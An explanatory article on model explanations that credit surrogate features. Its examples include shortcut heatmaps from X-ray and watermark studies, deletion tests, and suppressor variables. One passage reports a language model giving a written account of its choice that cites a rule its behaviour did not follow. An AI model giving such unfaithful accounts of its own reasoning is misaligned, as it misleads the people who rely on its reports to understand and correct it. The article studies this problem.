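# Proxy rationales: model explanations that cite surrogate features, and how to test them

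## What a model explanation claims and where a surrogate can enter

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that studies why a trained model produced a particular output. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input such as an X-ray or a loan application into an output such as a diagnosis or a refusal, through more numerical operations than anyone can usefully read. Researchers therefore explain the outputs with short accounts, in pictures, scores or words, of which input features mattered. Doctors, lenders, judges and software developers use these accounts to decide whether to trust an output, contest it or repair the model.

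An explanation can name the wrong feature, and the wrong feature is often a believable one. It correlates with the right one, or stands out more, or is easier to put into words. A feature of this sort is a surrogate feature, and an explanation that credits it in place of the feature that did the causal work is a proxy rationale. ("Proxy rationale" is a descriptive label here, not an established technical term.)

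### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. Each word in a text gets a number, while scores for an image usually appear as a heatmap. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive and negative, trained on data that happened to pair exclamation marks with praise. If the model has learned that pattern, an attribution should give the exclamation mark an abnormally high score.

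A selected rationale is part of the input, such as a few words or sentences, shown without scores. In one common design, a selector chooses some words and a predictor produces the output from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine such a system classifying a film review. The reviewer found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was short. The system outputs "negative" and displays the word "disappointed", but the output turns positive if someone replaces "Iran" with "Hawaii". The selector had learned that "Iran" goes with negative labels. It had also learned to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country's name as their reason, so it sent "disappointed" to the predictor instead. Jacovi and Goldberg dislike the word "rationale" for this format because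 it suggests a human intention behind the highlighting, but it remains the usual term.

The third kind is the self-explanation, a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that these accounts help people predict what a model will do, but it also catalogs the ways they fail. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explained its choice by saying that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving. In a related version of the dilemma, its choice broke that rule. The paper calls this a spurious attribution, meaning that the explanation cites a feature that had no influence on the decision. It also lists critical omissions, where the explanation leaves out a feature that demonstrably changes the decision.

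### Faithful and plausible

The film-review example illustrates the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for natural-language processing (NLP) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. "Disappointed" is a highly plausible explanation for a negative label, but in the imagined system it is unfaithful.

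Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. The judge would have been more wary of an implausible explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task better doesn't work either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't describe how the model reached its output.

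They add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and type of input.

### From explanation to model, and from model to world

Faithfulness concerns only the link between the explanation and the model. A surrogate can also enter in the link between the model and whatever it makes predictions about.

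"Cause" means something different for each link. A feature is a cause of the output if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes what the model outputs. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) describes the usual setup: the trained model stays fixed, its inputs are treated as causes that have no causes themselves, and an experiment consists of setting inputs and recording the output. A variable is a cause in the world if changing it would change the real quantity that the model predicts. Anyone with access to a model can look for causes of its output by running it again, but finding causes in the world requires an experiment on the world or prior knowledge of it.

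Surrogates often enter the second link through a confounder, a common cause that makes a feature and the target correlate although neither affects the other. A correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B and with a confounder causing both. Evidence from changing A can distinguish the two, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, but no amount of passive observation can do so by itself.

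DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, copying the data collection behind several published systems. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The two sources used different styles of laterality marker, the small label that tells left from right on the film. Source was the confounder because it determined both the marker's style and the diagnosis attached to the image. By contrast, the disease itself causes cloudy patches in the lungs, so that connection holds at any hospital.

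Two things the output might depend on, and two things a heatmap might highlight, give four combinations.

| The output depends on | The heatmap highlights | Link that fails | What a reader is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | Lung opacity | Neither | The model works from signs of disease, which is true |
| Laterality marker | Laterality marker | Model to world | The model uses a shortcut, provided the reader knows what the marker is |
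| Lung opacity | Laterality marker | Explanation to model | A sound model is broken |
| Laterality marker | Lung opacity | Both | A broken model is sound |

The surrogate in the last row is the lung. A radiologist expects to see it, and it stands in for the marker that actually changed the output. The imagined film-review system has the same structure, with "disappointed" in place of the lung.

Real networks don't always fit neatly into one row of the table. The heatmaps that DeGrave and colleagues produced sometimes highlighted the lungs and frequently highlighted the markers. To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction of the new marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. On images from a different hospital system,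 the networks lost half of their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. Their networks therefore belong mostly in the second row, where the heatmap is faithful but the model relied on a surrogate. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) reports a similar fault in a newer model, which estimates lung-cancer risk from chest scans. ECG electrodes on a patient's skin appear to inflate its score.

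A faithful explanation can display such a surrogate without identifying it as spurious. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that the heatmaps displayed the markers in exactly the same way as the lungs. The researchers recognized the problem because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

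The harder case in DeGrave and colleagues' study is how patients are positioned for the image. Part of the difference in positioning between sick and healthy patients was present in both datasets, so testing at the second set of hospitals could not reveal a network's reliance on it. Suppose one model responds to disease and another to posture, and the two features agree in every population that anyone can test. The models then make identical predictions and have identical validation records. Adding another hospital helps only if the two features disagree there. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but by assumption the data contain no such patient, so someone has to create the case deliberately.

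Oh and Jin consider the extreme case of a model that is right on every possible input. Its internal steps might still differ from those of the real process, since many mechanisms can produce the same behavior, and a perfectly faithful explanation would then describe the wrong mechanism. They accept that building known causal structure into the model can solve this problem, but answer that the modeler then supplied the structure and the explanation did not discover it. The argument seems sound to that extent, but it applies only to claims about how the world works. Models can still predict accurately, and explanations can still suggest hypotheses for outside testing, as the X-ray heatmaps did when they led the researchers to the markers.

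### The deletion test

The most common check on the link from explanation to model is the deletion test, which removes the features that an explanation names and measures how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave the test its two standard formulas in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. Let s(x) be the model's score for its original output on input x, typically the probability of the predicted class, and let R be the selected rationale.

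- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score supports the explanation, because the model lost confidence when the named words were removed. A negative score means the model grew more confident without them. For sufficiency, by contrast, a score near zero is good, because the named words alone nearly reproduce the original output. To test an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues treat the highest-scoring words as R and average the result over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

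Their results on movie reviews show that an explanation can be more plausible but less faithful. They explained the same classifier using attention weights and LIME. Attention weights are numbers that set how much each word contributes to the network's next stage of processing. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Attention better matched the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. Human judges might well have preferred attention, the less faithful explanation.

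The test has weaknesses. A review with words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change in the model's score may come from the unnatural text rather than the loss of the named words. Some explanation methods can also inflate the results of both formulas without describing the model any better. The two formulas can contradict each other even when everything works as intended.

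### A model that needs either of two words

A toy filter for customer complaints gives a message a score of 0.9 if it contains "broken" or "refund", and 0.1 otherwise. The message "The kettle arrived broken and I want a refund" therefore scores 0.9.

| Rationale R | Score without R | Comprehensiveness | Score of R alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "broken" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "kettle" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
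| "broken" and "refund" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

On its own, "broken" gets a perfect sufficiency score but the same comprehensiveness score as "kettle", which has no effect on the filter. Deleting "broken" changes nothing because "refund" is still there. If the filter required both words, either deleting "broken" or keeping only "broken" would lower the score to 0.1. The one-word rationale would then do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry inside networks, where researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another. When either of two components is enough, restoring one has an effect but breaking one does not. When both are necessary, the pattern reverses.

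The two scores can disagree without either being wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the conflict to the rationale, which could mean that the output depends on these features or that these features are enough to support it. They also prove that the scores can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In their four-feature model, one pair of features scores 13 on sufficiency, where lower is better, and 15 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Another pair scores 14 and 19, so it is worse on sufficiency but better on comprehensiveness. The choice of measure has to depend on the explanation's purpose, and for refused loan applicants the law provides some of the grounds for choosing.

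The toy filter also shows a problem with the definition of a cause of the output. Changing only "broken" or only "refund" doesn't change the output, so, read literally, the definition counts only the pair as a cause on this message, and neither word alone. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time. Either rock would have shattered the bottle, so it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

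Mueller recommends testing sets of possible causes together, and adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. For example, adding "broken" to a message that contains neither word would raise the filter's score. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so a practical search over a long input can't test them all and has to build them up step by step. It is less clear how often the problem arises. Mueller concedes that parallel causes inside a network usually add up, with each making a measurable difference, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. It is probably common among input words, since a reviewer who hates a film tends to say so more than once.

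### Other tests

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input, leaves the rest alone and compares the outputs, as with "Iran" and "Hawaii". A change of data distribution runs the model on data where the surrogate and the target no longer go together, as when the X-ray networks were tested on data from new hospitals. A matched control repeats a test without the variable under study, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches for comparison.

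A dataset has planted ground truth when its builders chose the rule linking input to label, so they know in advance which feature a correct explanation should name. But a model trained on that dataset may have learned something else. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) therefore first measures how much the model relies on the planted signal. The researchers take an input that lacks the signal and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with it. They add the signal and record the probability the model now gives to that class.

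## Heatmaps that highlight a watermark

The standard example of a heatmap exposing a shortcut is a horse classifier that depended on a photographer's watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small patches of a picture to a linear model. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Average precision on horses was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either.

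The heatmaps differed sharply. On a picture of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright mark. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures turned out to carry such a mark, which had escaped notice for years. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

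When Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the mark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output stayed the same. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled it a horse. These counterfactual edits establish that the mark was a cause of the Fisher vector classifier's output, and they would have done so without a heatmap. The heatmap helped by suggesting which corner of the picture to edit.

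That is useful because a photograph has so many things one could edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a computer to sort heatmaps into clusters, and found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting the heatmaps by eye. The network recognized airplanes partly by the padding added to a picture's borders to make it square. They again tested this by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

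Later accounts tend to credit the heatmap alone with exposing the model's reliance on the watermark. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that in the extreme case, explaining a single test image can reveal that a model relies on the copyright tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports training another network on the same benchmark and takes high scores at the watermark as confirmation that the network used it. This inference is sound only if the watermark would have scored low in a model that didn't use it.

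### From gradients to heatmaps

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The gradient fails where the output has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals its input x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 caused the output's entire increase from 0 to 1.

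Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients all the way from a neutral baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image. If F is the model's output, x the image and x′ the baseline, the score of pixel i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from black, and the integral averages the pixel's gradient over the fade. The factor in front multiplies this average by the pixel's distance from the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

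Completeness determines the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, while Shapley values, a method from economics, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that choosing between these answers seems somewhat subjective. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs only cover a family of methods chosen in advance.

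Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output score. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, layer by layer down to the pixels. The total stays constant. Two common variants are ε, which adds a small constant to keep the division stable, and αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks whose outputs agree on every possible input.

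### One watermark, three training sets

A watermark has sharp edges and bright pixels, so it might show up in a heatmap whatever the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a matched control. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

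The table gives each group's AUROC, which is the chance that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

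The fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the model relied on the watermark, because both tests use the same animal photographs and differ only in how the watermark is paired with species. AUROC falls less on unmarked pictures, probably because removing the watermark from every picture lowers all the dog scores together, and AUROC depends only on their order. As with the X-ray networks, the test needs pictures that break the pairing, and here someone had to suspect the watermark to prepare them.

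Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, the two variants of relevance propagation, Gradient SHAP (a close relative of Integrated Gradients), and Deconvolution, which sends only positive signals backward through the network. Each test picture appeared once with the watermark and once without. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, ignoring the scores' signs. A ratio of 1 means that the heatmap gives that area average importance.

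Without the watermark, the ratios were close to 1. With it, they were as follows, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Unmarked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Relevance propagation, ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

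The watermark received roughly twice the average importance in every setting. Its presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or balanced in training explained at most 3%. When the comparison included networks that had never seen a watermark, training explained 8% to 31%. But those networks gave the watermark the most importance, so a reader who took a bright watermark as a sign of a learned shortcut would have suspected the wrong models.

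### Edges and brightness

For comparison, Clark and colleagues ran the same pictures through a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbors. The filter uses no model, so it cannot reflect anything a model learned. Its ratio for the watermark was 1.7, the same as four of the five methods gave for the balanced networks. Even the raw picture gave a ratio of 1.4 when they used each pixel's brightness as its importance.

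They also retrained the networks with the color scale flipped, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as before, with AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.78 for the confounded group. Yet with Gradient SHAP and the ε variant, adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance in all three settings, and Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. The formula suggests that this happens because the default baseline is a grid of zeros. Zero now means white, so the pale watermark is close to the baseline, which shrinks the factor in front. A user could pick another baseline, but the task of telling cats from dogs gives no basis for choosing one. Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, and the two variants of relevance propagation changed in opposite directions.

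A second experiment replaced the watermark with overall lightness. To create the confounded version of a set of 30,000 photographs, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The shortcut was strong enough that AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. With four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only deconvolution behaved as a user would want, giving lightness extra importance in altered pictures only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

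### A model can react to a mark it never learned

Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps depend far more on salience, or how much a structure stands out in the picture, than on what the model learned. Their best evidence comes from comparing confounded with balanced training. The balanced networks rank pictures about equally well however the watermark is distributed, while the confounded networks depend on it heavily, yet the heatmaps barely differ between the two groups. Someone looking at a single heatmap that highlights the watermark couldn't tell which kind of network produced it. A balanced network may still use the watermark's pixels, for instance to subtract the mark from the animal underneath. Those pixels would then deserve some credit, even though they carry no information about the species.

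The networks trained on unmarked pictures are weaker evidence, because the watermark does seem to affect their output. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.85 when the watermark is mostly on dogs. The score would stay the same if the watermark had no effect and rise if it made pictures look more dog-like, so on average it must push these networks toward "cat". A heatmap that highlights the watermark could then faithfully show the model's reaction to something unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues compare heatmaps with the watermark's role in training, and not with how much the watermark changed each output, which can differ from its role in training.

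The 3% figure also understates the role of training, because half the pictures behind it have no watermark, and on those the networks' training could hardly affect the ratio. On watermarked pictures, the αβ variant gave a ratio of 2.0 for confounded networks and 1.7 for balanced ones. That difference might be useful to someone who has both networks, but in practice people usually have only one.

The two classifiers from 2019 are evidence against the strongest reading of the result. Both received the same horse picture with a copyright mark, but only the classifier that relied on the mark had a heatmap that highlighted it. If salience alone determined the heatmaps, both would have highlighted the mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to use different propagation rules for the two designs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the effect of salience varies with the model. Clark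 and colleagues tested only small convolutional networks, with three convolutional layers and default settings for every explanation method. They left out plain gradients and GradCAM, a popular method that scores regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer. There seems to be no published reply to the study yet.

### Random weights, familiar pictures

Plain gradients and GradCAM had done well in an earlier test of whether heatmaps depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a full-size image network, with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects what it learned should change substantially. The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation,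 which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap after randomization.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Clark's study discarded the signs, which may have hidden a difference between its networks. The watermark's scores might consistently favor "dog" in a confounded network but cancel out in a balanced one, so signed scores might separate the two groups better.

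The outline survives largely because Integrated Gradients and the ε variant both roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues kept a picture fixed and replaced the gradient with random numbers, the picture's structure still dominated the product. This multiplication probably also explains why the ε variant reversed when Clark and colleagues flipped the color scale.

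In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels, with over 95% training accuracy, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. An Integrated Gradients heatmap for a handwritten zero still showed a recognizable zero, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

Researchers still use the weight check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network, found that the heatmaps changed a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check doesn't support that conclusion, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong feature. Passing only rules out methods that ignore the model. Clark's design is a stricter test because every network in it works, and the heatmap has to show what one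 network learned that another did not.

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) examined the same dependence across 30,000 trained networks with different settings, such as activation function and initialization method. If a heatmap explains a prediction, changing the settings should affect the heatmap mainly by changing the prediction. For some heatmap methods, the settings affected the heatmap directly, and the link between heatmap and prediction was weaker in the best-performing networks. All the networks were very small, with under 5,000 parameters each, so the trend may not continue in the networks that hospitals would buy.

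### Shortcuts in medical images

Salience is a particular worry in medicine because the features that matter often also stand out. Clark and colleagues mention lesions in brain scans and cancerous cells in tissue samples. A heatmap that highlights a bright lesion looks like a success, but it might have highlighted the lesion whatever features the network was using.

Four years after the weight checks, Adebayo and three co-authors returned to heatmaps in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on those of children who had not reached puberty. The team counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it switched more than 85% of other pictures to the associated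 class, and as clean if each signal switched fewer than 10%.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal, scoring a perfect match as 1. On tagged hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients heatmaps scored 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 for clean networks. The gap was smaller for knees, at 0.47 against 0.41, and almost absent for dogs, at 0.79 against 0.77. So clean networks could trigger a false alarm, much as Clark and colleagues later found. All the heatmap methods did poorly on the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. Real shortcuts can also be hard to highlight. The paper cites a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which has no obvious location in an X-ray.

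The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When a classifier relied on a planted signal, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. People who saw heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible false signals, and the researchers did not count that as a rejection. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names in advance. The study used dogs rather than X-rays, so it provides little direct evidence about radiologists, who know far better what belongs in the image.

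Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how the study compared heatmaps. On one of its similarity measures, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 and ideal heatmaps 0.991, so the score is a poor guide to how informative a heatmap is. To test heatmaps directly, they trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, made heatmaps with Integrated Gradients, and trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network it came from. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another.

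On the second dataset, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier succeeded even with pictures that lacked the planted signal and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing unusual. Heatmaps can therefore contain much information about what a model learned. This is compatible with Clark's result because Clark reduces each heatmap to a single number for the watermarked area. But the classifier was trained on 140 networks, each labeled as having the shortcut or not, and later had to detect the same shortcut. A hospital that could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for, and could test its network by adding the mark to an X-ray and checking whether the output changes.

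## Variables that carry no information about the target but still receive credit

A model can benefit from a variable that, unlike the watermark on the horse pictures, gives no clue to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. If healthy 30-year-olds average 115, healthy 70-year-olds average 135, and the disease adds 20 at any age, then a reading of 135 is a warning sign at 30 but normal at 70. A good model therefore subtracts the baseline for the patient's age.

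Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it is unrelated to illness but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature, blood pressure.

An attribution for a 70-year-old would show that age lowered the risk score. That is true of the model, but a doctor could take it to mean that old age protects against the disease. A doctor who knew that it doesn't might reject a sound model. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are widespread, and suggest lighting and weather as examples in photographs. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) are more cautious. They write in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields.

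### A noisy signal and a reading of the noise

Haufe and several co-authors reduced the problem to two features in 2014. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 is the target plus noise, while X2 is only noise:

X1 = Y + H1

X2 = H2

Let H1 and H2 be normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. X2 is independent of Y, so a classifier that uses only X2 is right half the time. A classifier that uses only X1 should predict Y from the sign of X1. It is wrong when the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite to Y, so it is right about 84% of the time.

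A classifier with both features can use X2 to estimate the noise in X1. The best estimate of H1 is 0.8 × X2, and subtracting it gives the best possible rule for this problem:

f = X1 − 0.8 × X2 = Y + (H1 − 0.8 × H2)

The remaining noise has variance 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.6. The target still contributes +1 or −1, so a mistake now requires noise of at least 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations in the wrong direction, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

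For example, suppose Y is +1, H1 is −1.2 and H2 is −1.5. Then X1 is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. But X2 is −1.5, so the noise in X1 is probably about −1.2. Subtracting that from X1 gives f = 1.0, and the classifier correctly answers +1.

X2 can help predict Y, even though the two are independent, because they become dependent once X1 is known. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test. In their simplified model, the reading starts at 85, diabetes adds 40, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. A reading of 125 after 100 grams of carbohydrate needs no further explanation, whereas the same reading on an empty stomach suggests diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes, but among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have it. In Martin and Haufe's calculations, Shapley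 values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which someone could easily misread as a health benefit.

A simpler case has X1 = Y − X2, with X2 again independent of Y. Adding the two features recovers Y exactly, so the best rule gives each a weight of 1. Anyone who reads weights as importance would rank X2, which carries no information about Y on its own, equal to X1, the only feature that does.

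### What explanation methods report

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what popular explanation methods produce for the problem with correlated noise. These are the results for the example above, where X1 is −0.2, X2 is −1.5 and the output is 1.0.

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and approximately LIME | 1 | −0.8 |
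| Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Lower by 0.61 | Raise by 0.49 |

The gradient of a linear rule is its weights, and LIME's local linear fit recovers roughly the same weights, up to scale. The size of each weight depends partly on its variable's units. If X2 were rescaled to have a standard deviation of 0.25, its weight would be −3.2, more than three times that of X1, although its role would be the same.

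With a baseline of zero, each Integrated Gradients score here is the weight times the feature's value. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, gives the same scores when it treats the features as independent. X1 contributes against the answer, and X2 contributes more than the entire output. Accounting for the correlation still leaves X2 with most of the credit.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would bring the output to the boundary between the classes. Here that means changing both features, even though changing X2 in the world would not affect Y.

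X1 points the wrong way in this example, which happens only 16% of the time, but all these methods give X2 some credit on almost every input.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already found the same problem in experiments. They generated 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images at several signal levels. The signal that determined the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left.

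Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation gave substantial importance to the upper right corner in heatmaps averaged over many images. Relevance propagation gave that corner much more importance than it gave the lower left corner, which contained signal without the distracting pattern. LIME's importance scores separated class-related pixels from the others with a median AUROC of only about 0.6.

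### Deleting the noise reading

The deletion test does not reveal the problem. Without X2, the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 84%, so an explanation that cites X2 as important looks faithful. Shuffling X2's values among the cases, another common test, lowers accuracy to about 78% because the rule then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in X1.

In the example above, the two formulas from DeYoung and colleagues make X2 look like a nearly ideal rationale. Suppose removing a feature means setting it to its average, zero. Removing X2 changes the output from 1.0 to −0.2, so its comprehensiveness is 1.2. Keeping only X2 gives an output of 1.2, so its sufficiency is −0.2, which is near ideal. If X1 is the rationale, comprehensiveness is −0.2 and sufficiency is 1.2, so the feature that carries all the information about the class fails both tests.

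The calculation is correct. The test measures whether the output depends on a feature, and this output does depend on X2. Whether that makes X2 important is disputed.

### Does an important feature have to be associated with the target?

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: an attribution method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients lack this property because they credit X2, which has no such association.

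They justify the requirement by how people use attributions. A radiologist checks whether the highlighted tissue is related to cancer, a scientist looks for unknown factors in a disease, and a doctor looks for something to treat. All three assume that an important feature carries information about the target, which X2 does not do by itself.

The requirement is deliberately weak. It does not rule out shortcuts, since a watermark that is correlated with horses meets it. It also does not identify causes. X1 meets the requirement because it is an effect of Y, but changing X1 would not change Y, just as lowering a fever does not cure an infection.

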